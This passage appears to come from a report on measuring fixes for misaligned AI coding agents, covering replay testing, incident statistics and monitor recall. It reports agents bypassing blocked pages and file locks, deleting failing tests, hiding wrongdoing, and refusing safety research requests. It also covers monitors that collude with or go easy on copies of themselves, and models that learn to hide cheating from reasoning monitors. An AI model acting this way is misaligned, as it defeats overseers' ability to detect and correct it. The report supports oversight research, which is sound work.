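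Plotting the rate for several weeks before and after the fix would show how much it normally moves. The company can also track a habit that the fix shouldn't affect. Suppose a fix targets agents' use of link shorteners, and confirmed cases fall by 50%, but cases of agents deleting failing tests fall by 40% in the same month. If the second drop reflects a general change in traffic or monitoring, the fix accounts for a fall of only about 17% (0.5 divided by 0.6 is 0.83). This adjustment may understate the fix's effect, because training an agent to respect one kind of obstacle may also improve its behaviour around others.

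### Old and new agents over the same weeks

Random assignment removes most of these problems. When an employee starts a task, the system randomly sends it to the old or new agent, and the same monitor checks both. An outage or a new safeguard then affects both agents, and each gets about the same share of difficult tasks.

Software companies often do something similar, called a canary release, in which they first release an update to a small share of users. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary test for business AI systems in which the new version might take 10% of live traffic while the old version handles the rest, with the same automatic scoring for both. A 10% share limits the damage if the new version is bad, but detecting a halving of the incident rate would take about 3.5 times as much total traffic as with an even split, because the new agent would produce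 so few incidents.

With a misalignment fix, the company is usually worried about the old agent. Keeping it running for a month to get a better estimate may be reasonable if the agent uses link shorteners, but would be hard to justify if it deletes other people's jobs. The company could limit the experiment to tasks without access to sensitive systems, but the result would then apply only to those tasks.

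Employees can also spoil the randomisation. If they recognise the old agent and restart difficult tasks until they get the new one, the new agent ends up with harder work. Counting every incident under the agent first assigned to the task avoids this bias but makes the difference between the agents look smaller. The agents can also affect each other if they share notes or code, because an old agent's workaround may turn up in the new agent's session. Assigning whole teams to one agent, instead of single tasks, would reduce this, but the comparison would be less precise because there are far fewer teams than tasks and each team has its own habits.

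### Replaying past tasks

In a replay, the company has a model redo a real past task from the start to see what it does. The company can do this before shipping the fix, with both the original and the fixed agent, so that each faces the same requests. To save compute, the company can instead keep the transcript up to some point and have the model produce only what comes next.

The main difficulty is recreating the agent's environment. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to rerun a session. A mock replay gives the new model the tool results recorded in the original session, and a live replay runs against current systems. In the link-shortening session, recorded results would work until the new agent tried an address the old one hadn't. In a live replay, the blocked page might no longer be blocked. Ordinary software testing has the same trade-off. *FIRE*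 (2026), a paper on testing software changes against production systems, notes that simulated services can leave out important behaviour, while full copies need current data, configuration and sometimes special hardware.

Williams and colleagues show how large the resulting errors can be. They replayed real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, having a newer one write the next reply. One habit they tracked was "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The live rate for GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. Replay predicted 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2. A company that had tried to fix this habit and compared the replay rate with the old live rate would have concluded that the habit had fallen by 85%, even though the live rate roughly tripled.

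Most of that error came from differences between the replay environment and the real one. The researchers found this by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removes any error from using another model's transcripts. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. It is better to compare a replay of the new agent with a replay of the old one, because both run in the same imperfect environment. Even this can fail if the imperfection affects one agent more than the other.

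Williams and colleagues also tried replay on coding agents, drawing on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's Codex agent. A language model simulated the results of tool calls, using the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. When another model compared real and simulated endings, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

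When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's internal coding sessions with the same model, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the original sessions. Any company that plans to use replay should make this check first, because a replay that can't reproduce the old agent's known incident rate is poor evidence of the new agent's rate. The result applies only to sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. Sessions that depend heavily on outside systems may be harder to reproduce, and they give the agent more opportunities to cause the kinds of incident that companies worry about most.

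The choice of sessions can also make a useless fix look good. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done something destructive, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had both models choose the next action. Even the model that had originally acted destructively did so again less than half the time. Suppose a company replayed only the new agent on 100 sessions in which the old agent had acted destructively, and saw 45 destructive actions. It might report a 55% improvement, even though the old agent might also have taken 45 if replayed. OpenAI similarly warns that when it replays past incidents, the model might not repeat an action because of randomness or an imperfectly rebuilt environment.

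Replaying only bad sessions has another bias, which Anthropic acknowledges in its behavioural audit. A new model that misbehaves just as often, but in different situations, will look better than it is. A random sample of past sessions avoids this bias but will contain few incidents if the misbehaviour is rare.

In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview took fewer destructive actions than Opus 4.6 whichever model's sessions it continued, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions. One possible reason is that models behave differently when the earlier steps aren't their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text contradicting models' usual preferences into their earlier replies, on questions such as whether they preferred independent or big-budget games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to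 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. It also often went back to its usual preference without reporting, and perhaps without noticing, that the text had been changed.

In a replay, a new agent that starts halfway through the old agent's workaround might therefore abandon it for reasons unrelated to the fix. Some of the clues that it didn't write the earlier steps are accidental. Wang and colleagues found that their software had left hidden formatting tags in some transcripts, and that removing them substantially changed how often models denied that the text was theirs. Starting the replay from the beginning of the task avoids this problem, but the company then has to simulate much more of the session.

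Replays are harder to recognise than ordinary tests. In the OpenAI study, a detector classified about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests. The share of replays it classified as evaluations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations. Coding agents may recognise replays more easily. When outside testers asked Mythos Preview to tell real sessions from versions of the same tasks rerun in evaluation software, it was right 78% of the time.

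Replay can also miss the worst behaviour. Before Anthropic allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview, it tested the model for 24 hours, partly by replaying a week of real coding requests under offline monitoring. It found no reason to hold the model back, but the most concerning incidents emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't tested long sessions hard enough, and that finding such rare behaviour takes many transcripts.

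Replay seems most useful for checking a common behavior or comparing simple changes. Lim and Neo used it to test an instruction, the simplest kind of fix. They had models continue real sessions in which a file the agent needed to edit was locked, with another model simulating the user and the tools. In some runs, the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited bypassing the lock. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it entirely, but Kimi K3 still did sometimes. Since the sessions were the same with and without the instruction, a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the difference.

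### How much traffic a comparison needs

Suppose reviewers confirm 20 incidents before a fix and 10 after it, in equal amounts of traffic, and pipeline recall hasn't changed. If the fix had done nothing, each of the 30 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about 10% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. The table shows the p-value for different numbers of incidents, where the count halves after the fix in every row.

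| Confirmed before and after | Two-sided p-value | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 0.30 | 87% fall to 61% rise |
| 20 and 10 | 0.10 | 79% fall to 12% rise |
| 40 and 20 | 0.01 | 72% fall to 12% fall |
| 80 and 40 | Below 0.001 | 67% fall to 26% fall |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of the incident rate at the usual 5% significance threshold, a company needs enough traffic to expect about 50 confirmed incidents before the fix and 25 after it. If 1% of transcripts contain an incident before the fix and the pipeline catches 80% of them, that takes 6,250 transcripts in each period. If only one transcript in 10,000 contains an incident, it takes 625,000.

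These figures assume that incidents are independent, which they often aren't. One employee's badly configured sandbox might cause a dozen workarounds in a week. If incidents always came in pairs, a drop from 40 incidents to 20 would be no better evidence than a drop from 20 to 10 independent ones. When 20 incidents are expected in a month, the count has a standard deviation of about 4.5 from chance alone, but about 7.5 if the underlying rate also varies by 30% from month to month. More transcripts from the same month won't reduce that extra variation, so the company needs more months or a randomised comparison.

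When a fix seems to have removed a habit completely, the company can still calculate how common the habit might be. If a monitor with perfect recall finds no incidents in n transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. With imperfect recall, the limit becomes

upper limit on the incident rate = 3 / (n × recall)

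After 10,000 transcripts with no detected incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.03% with perfect recall and about 0.04% with 80% recall. If n counts only transcripts that the monitor read, recall should cover only the stages after transcripts are selected for monitoring. Otherwise, the calculation accounts for the unread traffic twice.

The strength of this evidence depends on how common the behavior was before the fix. If the old rate was 1%, those 10,000 transcripts would have produced about 80 confirmed incidents, so finding none would be strong evidence of a large improvement. Finding none would be unremarkable if the old rate was 0.01%, which would have produced an average of 0.8. The earlier rate also matters for the clearest cover-ups by Mythos Preview, where the model hid something it had done wrong. Anthropic's pipeline found these in fewer than one in a million coding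 transcripts from early versions and in none from the final version. Even at a rate of one in a million, a sample of a million transcripts would contain no cover-ups 37% of the time.

Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more data than counting a known one, because someone has to notice it first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations would identify any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, with a 5% chance of missing any of them. Under those assumptions, the audit could rule out new kinds only above a rate of about 0.003%, or roughly 20 cases in the sample, which is nearly seven times the limit given by the 3/n formula.

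The company should choose its main measure and the length of the comparison before it looks at the results. Otherwise it could keep checking until the count happened to be low, or pick whichever habit had improved most. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and statistical tests before they saw the live data for GPT-5.4. They later found a programming error that had weakened one of the methods they compared with replay. Correcting it raised the p-value for that comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the results, they stopped treating the test as confirmation.

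### Keeping the monitor out of the fix

All of these comparisons work only if the company hasn't trained the agent against the monitor. An agent rewarded for avoiding flags can learn to stop the misaligned behavior, or to continue it in ways the monitor misses. Both lower the flag rate, so the company can't tell from that rate which one happened.

Anthropic tries to avoid this with a three-way split, modelled on the training, validation and test sets used in machine learning. Its outer layer of oversight, which includes monitoring of live use, serves as the test set. When that layer reveals a problem, developers build a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it and try possible fixes against it. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, different from both.

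For the link-shortening habit, the monitor would first reveal the problem in employees' sessions. Developers would then write perhaps 50 test tasks with blocked web pages and use them to choose between fixes. They might train the agent on other obstacles, such as locked files and missing permissions. They would not look at the monitor again until they had shipped the fix. If it then raised fewer flags and its recall had not dropped, the agent would probably have learned something general about obstacles, because neither the training data nor the choice of fix had depended on the monitor's output.

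Anthropic describes a case in which its models had begun to refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance in its safety training data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so a drop in refusals of those requests was better evidence that the fix had worked than it would have been if the company had trained the models to accept them.

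The separation isn't complete, because the monitor still influences which problems the company works on. Anthropic acknowledges this indirect influence and warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation could have a similar effect to training on it, especially when developers can adjust many things at once. The risk is greatest if developers use the monitor to choose between fixes. Suppose incidents average 20 a month, and developers try five fixes for a month each, none of which works. By chance, the best of the five will have about 15 incidents on average, which looks like a 25% improvement. Another month of data would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't help if the chosen fix had made the behaviour harder to detect, because the monitor would keep missing it.

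Repeated fixes can reduce recall even if nobody uses the monitor in this way. Suppose 800 of a company's 1,000 monthly workarounds use link shorteners, which its monitor always catches, and 200 use other methods, which it always misses. Each time the company sees too many flags, it ships a fix that halves the link-shortener cases and doesn't affect the others.

| Fixes so far | Caught | Missed | Recall | Fall in confirmed incidents | Fall in all incidents |
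|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | | |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 33% | 88% | 70% |

The fixes are real improvements, and the agent hasn't learned anything about the monitor. Recall falls because the company fixes the problems the monitor catches, so the monitor misses a growing share of those that remain. Testing the monitor on the original set of known positives wouldn't reveal the drop, because that set still contains four link-shortener cases for every one of the others.

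Repeated fixes therefore weaken the separation, though much more slowly than training on the monitor's verdicts would. Fixes that address a general cause should weaken it less than fixes for one visible symptom, because they are more likely to reduce the missed cases too. The company can also measure recall again after each fix, using new known positives found without the monitor. When incidents are common enough, the best way to find these is to label a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

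A company can also keep a second monitor, built differently, that developers don't consult while they work on fixes. But if the second monitor finds something serious, the company can't responsibly ignore it to protect the measurement. Once developers start fixing what the second monitor finds, that monitor is subject to the same selection as the first, and the company needs a new one for the next comparison.

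## When the monitor is a model similar to the agent

A second monitor helps only if it catches incidents that the first one misses, and it may not catch them if both run on similar models. A single monitor may likewise miss incidents if its model is similar to the agent. In April, Anthropic's internal monitors used Claude Opus 4.6 to check Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model from the same family. Claude models had also done much of the grading and monitoring during Mythos Preview's training and testing.

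A monitor similar to the agent can miss incidents in three ways. It may share the agent's blind spots, so if the agent treats a short link as a normal way to reach a blocked page, the monitor may too. It may generally flag such workarounds but be more lenient when the text resembles its own. Or it may recognise the agent as another copy of itself and deliberately hide what the agent did, which researchers call collusion.

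### Shared blind spots

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they pick up many of the same misconceptions, even when different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

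Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, regardless of developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, in a study of 130 models that excluded pairs from the same developer. If this trend continues, companies will find it harder to get an independent second opinion as models improve.

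Goel and colleagues also tested a task closer to a monitor's job, in which nine models judged whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this, because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen 2.5 judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Similarity may have caused the higher scores, since a judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it, but the experiment doesn't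 prove this.

In coding traffic, an incident in a blind spot shared by the monitor and the agent would look harmless to the monitor. It would score as low as ordinary sessions, rather than just below the threshold, where reviewers might look. The Mythos 5 security incident may be a partial example, since Anthropic's newer monitors would have accepted the agent's claim that its environment was simulated.

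A monitor similar to the agent can also share its mechanical limits, such as the size of its context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). In *Telling FIBS* (2026), three large models scored the steps of their own runs on two sabotage benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. For 228 steps by one of them, Nemotron-3 Ultra, the monitor's prompt was too long for the context window, so those steps got no score. On BashArena, Nemotron-3 Ultra left 1,372 steps unscored and Kimi K3 left 1,258, because they gave no verdict or ran out of space. A company that records a missing verdict as "not flagged" will undercount incidents in its longest sessions, and a fix that shortens sessions will change how many verdicts are missing.

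### What correlated errors cost

Suppose two monitors each catch 80 of 100 incidents. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the incidents that the first misses, so together they miss 4. If their errors are correlated, they miss more:

share both miss = miss rate² + correlation × miss rate × (1 − miss rate)

With a miss rate of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both monitors miss an incident is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so together they miss 12 incidents in 100.

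| Out of 100 incidents | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors catch | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first catches | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second catches | 16 | 8 |
| Both miss | 4 | 12 |

Adding the second monitor raises recall from 80% to 96% if the two monitors' misses are independent, but only to 88% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. The 0.5 is illustrative, because the exam results don't translate directly into a correlation between monitors of coding agents.

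A company can't judge the correlation from how often its monitors agree, because nearly all transcripts are harmless and both monitors pass most of them. Take the link-shortening company, with 1,000 incidents in 100,000 transcripts, and give it two monitors with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. They would agree on 97.7% of transcripts if their errors were independent and on 98.9% if the correlation were 0.5, for incidents and false alarms alike. Goel and colleagues deal with this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

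similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. To use a measure like this for recall, a company needs transcripts that people have already confirmed as incidents, including some that neither monitor flagged.

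### Estimating misses from overlap

It is tempting to avoid that work by estimating the missed incidents from the overlap between the two monitors. Ecologists do this with fish, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and catch a second batch. If half the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. With monitors, the calculation is

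estimated total = (caught by first × caught by second) / caught by both

When the errors are independent, this gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 incidents, which is correct. When the correlation is 0.5, it gives 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. In the second case, the two monitors together caught 88 incidents, so the company would conclude that they missed about 1, when they actually missed 12.

The estimated number of misses falls as the monitors become more alike. If the correlation rose to 0.9, they would miss 18 incidents together, but they would disagree about so few of the rest that the estimate would be close to zero. A company that moved both monitors to the same new model might therefore report better coverage while its real coverage got worse.

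Even monitors from unrelated models will have correlated errors, because some incidents are easier to catch than others. Suppose 60 of the 100 incidents are obvious and both monitors catch them all. The other 40 are subtle, and each monitor catches a random half. Together they miss 10 incidents, but the formula estimates about 1. The company can correct this by applying the formula to each kind of incident separately. Among the subtle ones, each monitor catches 20 and both catch 10, so the formula gives the correct total of 40. This doesn't help with incidents that neither monitor can recognise, because none of them enter the data.

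The method can also overestimate misses if the monitors have different strengths. An action monitor and a chain-of-thought monitor might each catch 80 incidents, with 60 caught by both and none missed by both. The formula would then give an estimate of about 7 misses. So an overlap estimate isn't even a reliable lower limit on the number of missed incidents, unless the company knows which way the errors are correlated.

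### Leniency towards its own work

A model can judge the same action differently depending on whether it appears to have taken the action itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this on ten models by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. The model rated a piece of code in a new conversation where a user asked for a review, in the same reply in which it wrote the code, or in answer to a follow-up question after writing it.

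The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated code that passed its tests from code that failed. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code, mainly because it rated failing code more generously. In another test, the code carried out a malicious instruction planted in the files, and in one setting the bias made the monitor five times as likely to approve it. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably help.

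Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more, and the effect was usually strongest when the model really had written the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as if Sonnet had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a self-monitor only on another model's transcripts would therefore have missed the effect.

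Developers can avoid this bias by copying the transcript into a fresh conversation. They may prefer to ask the agent a follow-up question, which is cheaper because the model can reuse computation it has already done, but this makes the monitor worse. Offline monitors can easily avoid the bias because they review a finished transcript. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it isn't clear how large the bias would be in long coding sessions.

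A monitor can still recognise a familiar style in a fresh conversation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that judges tend to favour their own answers and those of models from the same family. One explanation is that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is especially predictable to it.

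Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether several Claude models judged agents' transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. Some transcripts contained unacceptable actions, such as an agent raising its own permissions. A small Claude model had produced all the transcripts, but the prompt attributed each one either to Claude or to another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient toward transcripts attributed to Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured those transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of ten, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1.

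This is good evidence that a label has little effect on the stronger models. But Khullar and colleagues also found that labels had little effect, and the same models were much more lenient when the code appeared as their own earlier work. Anthropic also deliberately used transcripts that none of the tested models had written, so the test couldn't show whether a model goes easier on its own style. A company could test that by having the monitor judge its own model's transcripts before and after another model rewords them without changing the actions.

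Leniency would appear in flag data as lower recall on agents from the monitor's own family. Suppose a company's monitor catches 65% of incidents from the company's own agent and 80% of similar incidents from another developer's agent. The first set may be harder to catch. If an outside monitor catches 80% of both sets, difficulty is a less likely explanation, which leaves leniency or a blind spot that the agent and monitor share. The rewriting test could help distinguish these two, because changing the style should reduce leniency but not remove a blind spot.

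### Deliberate cooperation between copies

To collude, the monitor would have to identify the incident, recognise that reporting it would harm another model, and give a clean verdict to protect that model. Two copies of the same model could do this without communicating, because they could reach the same decision separately. A colluding monitor might also report minor incidents and obvious tests to keep its users' trust while clearing only the serious incidents, in which case it would still do well on ordinary recall tests.

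Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results include a model monitoring copies of itself, although the company designed the test to measure how well agents hide. A monitor based on Opus 4.6 watched agents that were attempting secret side tasks. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 agents succeeded undetected in 0% to 3% of runs. At the highest effort, they attempted the side task in over 90% of runs but never succeeded undetected, because they nearly always mentioned it in their reasoning and the monitor flagged it. The monitor clearly didn't protect copies of itself as a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents succeeded undetected in fewer than 1% of runs, which might suggest that the monitor was slightly lenient towards Opus, but Opus is also the more capable agent. Mythos Preview, which is more capable still, succeeded undetected in 4% to 5% of runs.

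For its April report, Anthropic looked for collusion more directly. Researchers read transcripts from training and testing, some of them chosen at random, and saw no warning signs that the scoring models had intentionally tampered with scores. The company also ran several small sets of trap scenarios in which a misaligned model acting as monitor might deliberately overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Staff also read some of the reasoning that the live monitors wrote before their verdicts and judged that the monitors reported what they noticed.

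Anthropic admits that the trap scenarios were few and probably not very realistic, since a model had generated them. Opus 4.6 did the grading, which was largely automatic, so if Claude models do cover for each other, it might have covered for the model under test. Anthropic doesn't give the number of scenarios, but a model that colluded in 14% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 of them without colluding.

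The manual reading is better evidence because people made the judgments, but it could only have revealed fairly common collusion. If the researchers' tens of hours came to 40, and each transcript took ten minutes, they would have read 240 transcripts. If a third of those were chosen at random, the random sample would be 80. If the scoring models had covered up an incident in 1% of transcripts, a sample that size would include none of them 45% of the time.

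Anthropic argues more broadly that its models are too bad at hiding things to collude reliably. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company claims in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The author objects that the supporting evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognise. That objection is fair, but it applies less to Anthropic's experience with live traffic, where its pipeline caught several of the most serious incidents caused by Mythos Preview.

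A monitor that fails to flag its own model's incidents may be biased rather than colluding. Khullar and colleagues point out that the bias they found has effects similar to collusion, in models that almost certainly have no hidden plan. When a company measures a fix, the cause of the misses matters less than whether recall changed. The cause matters more when the company decides whether to trust the monitor at all, because it can measure a steady bias using known positives, but can't rely on them if the monitor treats tests differently from real incidents.

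### When the fix changes the monitor too

These problems could all affect a before-and-after comparison, even if the company never changes its monitor. For instance, a fix may make the agent more or less like the monitor. The problem is bigger if the company upgrades the monitor to the fixed model or trains the monitor on the same data as the fix, because the same training then changes both how the agent behaves and what the monitor flags.

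Suppose a fix for the link-shortening habit is meant to teach the model to accept a blocked page. Some of the training examples involve users who had allowed short links, and the model wrongly learns that short links are generally fine. The agent keeps shortening links, but a monitor built on the same model stops flagging them. A successful fix could instead make the monitor stricter, because the model has learned to respect obstacles. The table gives invented figures for both cases. Before the fix, there were 1,000 incidents a month and the old monitor caught 800.

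| After the fix | Incidents | Caught by the old monitor | Caught by a monitor built on the fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix worked, and the new monitor has 95% recall | 500 | 400 | 475 |
| The fix failed, and the new monitor has 40% recall | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |

With the new monitor, the failed fix appears to have halved the incidents and looks better than the fix that worked. Freezing the old monitor avoids this error. If the company also wants to use the new monitor, it should test its recall on known positives that people labelled. If the new model supplied the labels, they would shift along with its verdicts, and the new monitor would appear to have near-perfect recall.

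The agent and monitor can also drift together gradually, without a deliberate upgrade. Anthropic uses the same tools to monitor reinforcement learning and to filter the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples. If those tools don't flag a workaround as wrong, examples of it can stay in the training data. The next agent may learn the workaround, and a monitor from the same family may then miss it in live use. Pombal and colleagues similarly warn that judges' self-preference can distort model development, especially when models help to improve themselves. Freezing the monitor would keep the measurement consistent, but the monitor would already have the blind spot.

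### The case for a strong related model

Despite these problems, a company's best single monitor may well be a model similar to its agent. A monitor has to understand the agent's actions to judge them, and the strongest model a company can safely use on its internal code is often its own. In the exam data, Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they couldn't give credit for right answers to questions they would have got wrong. A weak monitor from another company might similarly flag competent work and miss subtle flaws because it doesn't understand what the agent did.

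Similarity may also affect stronger judges less. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 for the smallest Qwen judge and 0.42 for the largest. For the Llama judges, it fell from 0.65 in the smallest to 0.35 in the newest large one. But it was 0.65 for both Gemma judges, so larger judges aren't always less affected.

The choice is different for a second monitor, because a mediocre monitor unrelated to the first can add as much as an excellent related one. If the first has 80% recall, adding a related monitor with the same recall and an error correlation of 0.5 leaves 12% of incidents uncaught. An unrelated monitor with independent errors would need only 40% recall to match that, since 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. In practice it would need more, because subtle incidents are hard for every monitor, and a weaker monitor would probably raise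 more false alarms.

### Comparing the remedies

A monitor from another developer should reduce leniency and make collusion much less likely, but it will remove only some of the shared blind spots. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, when two models of average accuracy with the same company and architecture both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 54% of the time. For models that shared neither, the figure was still about 40%, three times the rate for random guesses. On the smaller leaderboard, which had no data on architecture, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points. Developers may differ more in what they teach models about acceptable conduct than in what their models know about chemistry or law, so an outside monitor could do better on agent transcripts than these figures suggest. Companies also have to keep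 internal code away from competitors, which may limit their choice of outside monitors to open-weight models they can run themselves.

Adding more monitors and taking a majority vote is a poor way to use outside models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. In an exam, nobody can tell which model is right without the answer key, but a company can send a transcript to a reviewer whenever any monitor flags it. This would catch more incidents than a vote, but it would also raise more false alarms.

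An older model from the same family has a clear advantage for measuring a fix because its training ended before the fix existed, so the fix can't have changed its standards. But it still shares much of the agent's ancestry, and it may fall behind as agents improve. In SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview evaded the Opus 4.6 monitor more often than older agents did, mainly because it kept the side task out of its written reasoning.

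A company with two monitors can also run a disagreement audit, in which people review the transcripts that only one monitor flagged. The next table shows how this would work for the link-shortening company's two monitors if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The first monitor misses 200 incidents.

| Transcripts that people could read | Number of transcripts | Incidents the first monitor missed | Frequency |
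|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the second monitor | 570 | 80 | 1 in 7 |
| Flagged by neither monitor | 97,640 | 120 | 1 in 814 |

Reading the 570 disagreements is a very efficient way to find 80 of the missed incidents, but it can't reveal the other 120, which both monitors missed. If the two monitors are closely related models, there will be fewer disagreements to read and more incidents that neither catches.

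People can find the incidents that both monitors missed only by reading transcripts chosen without either monitor's verdict, through random sampling or text search. To find ten by random sampling, they would have to read about 8,000 transcripts that neither monitor flagged. They should also read the original transcripts rather than summaries, because a summary by a related model may leave out the action that the monitor failed to recognise.

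A company that can do only some of this could reasonably use a strong related model to protect its systems, a frozen older model to compare traffic from before and after the fix, and a modest outside model for disagreement audits. It should reserve at least some of its reviewers' time for random transcripts of live coding sessions from both periods.

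## When a fix makes the agent's reasoning harder to read

A fix can lower a monitor's recall by changing the text the agent writes, even if developers freeze the monitor and keep it out of training. If the fix teaches the agent to leave out its reason for making a short link, but the agent still makes the link, a monitor that reads the reasoning will flag fewer sessions, just as it would if the fix had worked.

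Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model did, or why, from what the model wrote. A company that judges fixes by its monitors' flags needs to know whether monitorability changed along with behaviour.

### How training can hide a habit without removing it

The most direct way to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor is to penalise it. During training, a monitor scores each attempt for suspicious reasoning, and the developer subtracts the score from the reward. The model can then get a higher reward by dropping either the behaviour or the words that reveal it. Baker and colleagues tested such a penalty in March 2025. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) say this work showed that the visible evidence can disappear faster than the behaviour.

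Zhou and Tao ran a related experiment on a small Llama model. They rewarded it for solving programming problems, but based the reward on one test that the model could see, so it could cheat by writing code that just returned the expected answer. They used hidden tests to measure how often it did this. In six runs, they also penalised the model for settling on its answer early in its reasoning, because a model that cheats doesn't need to work out a solution.

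By the end of training, the median penalised score was zero in all six runs. The share of solutions that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one was 9%, 13% and 16% in three of the runs, and 88%, 93% and 94% in the others. The runs used two versions of the penalty, and runs with the same version differed only in random seed. In the runs where cheating had taken over, the models had learned to open with generic planning, so the telltale commitment came after the point where the monitor checked for it. The experiment used one small model, only three runs for each version of the penalty, and a monitor that measured timing rather than meaning. But it clearly shows that a low score from a monitor used in training can accompany almost any amount of misbehaviour.

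Penalties don't always backfire. Zhou and Tao cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that the damage occurs when the rewards for reasoning and for results conflict. They also note that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models against a detector in a similar environment and got honest ones when they used stronger penalties and tighter limits on how much training could change the model. The company's problem is that an honest model and one that hides its cheating can get the same score.

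Training can also make reasoning less informative when the reward depends only on outputs. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks that rewarded something other than the stated goal. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In the other tasks, the models learned to favour one developer's chatbot when judging equally good answers, and to write code that passed some tests and failed others. The models showed the wrongly rewarded behaviour 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward.

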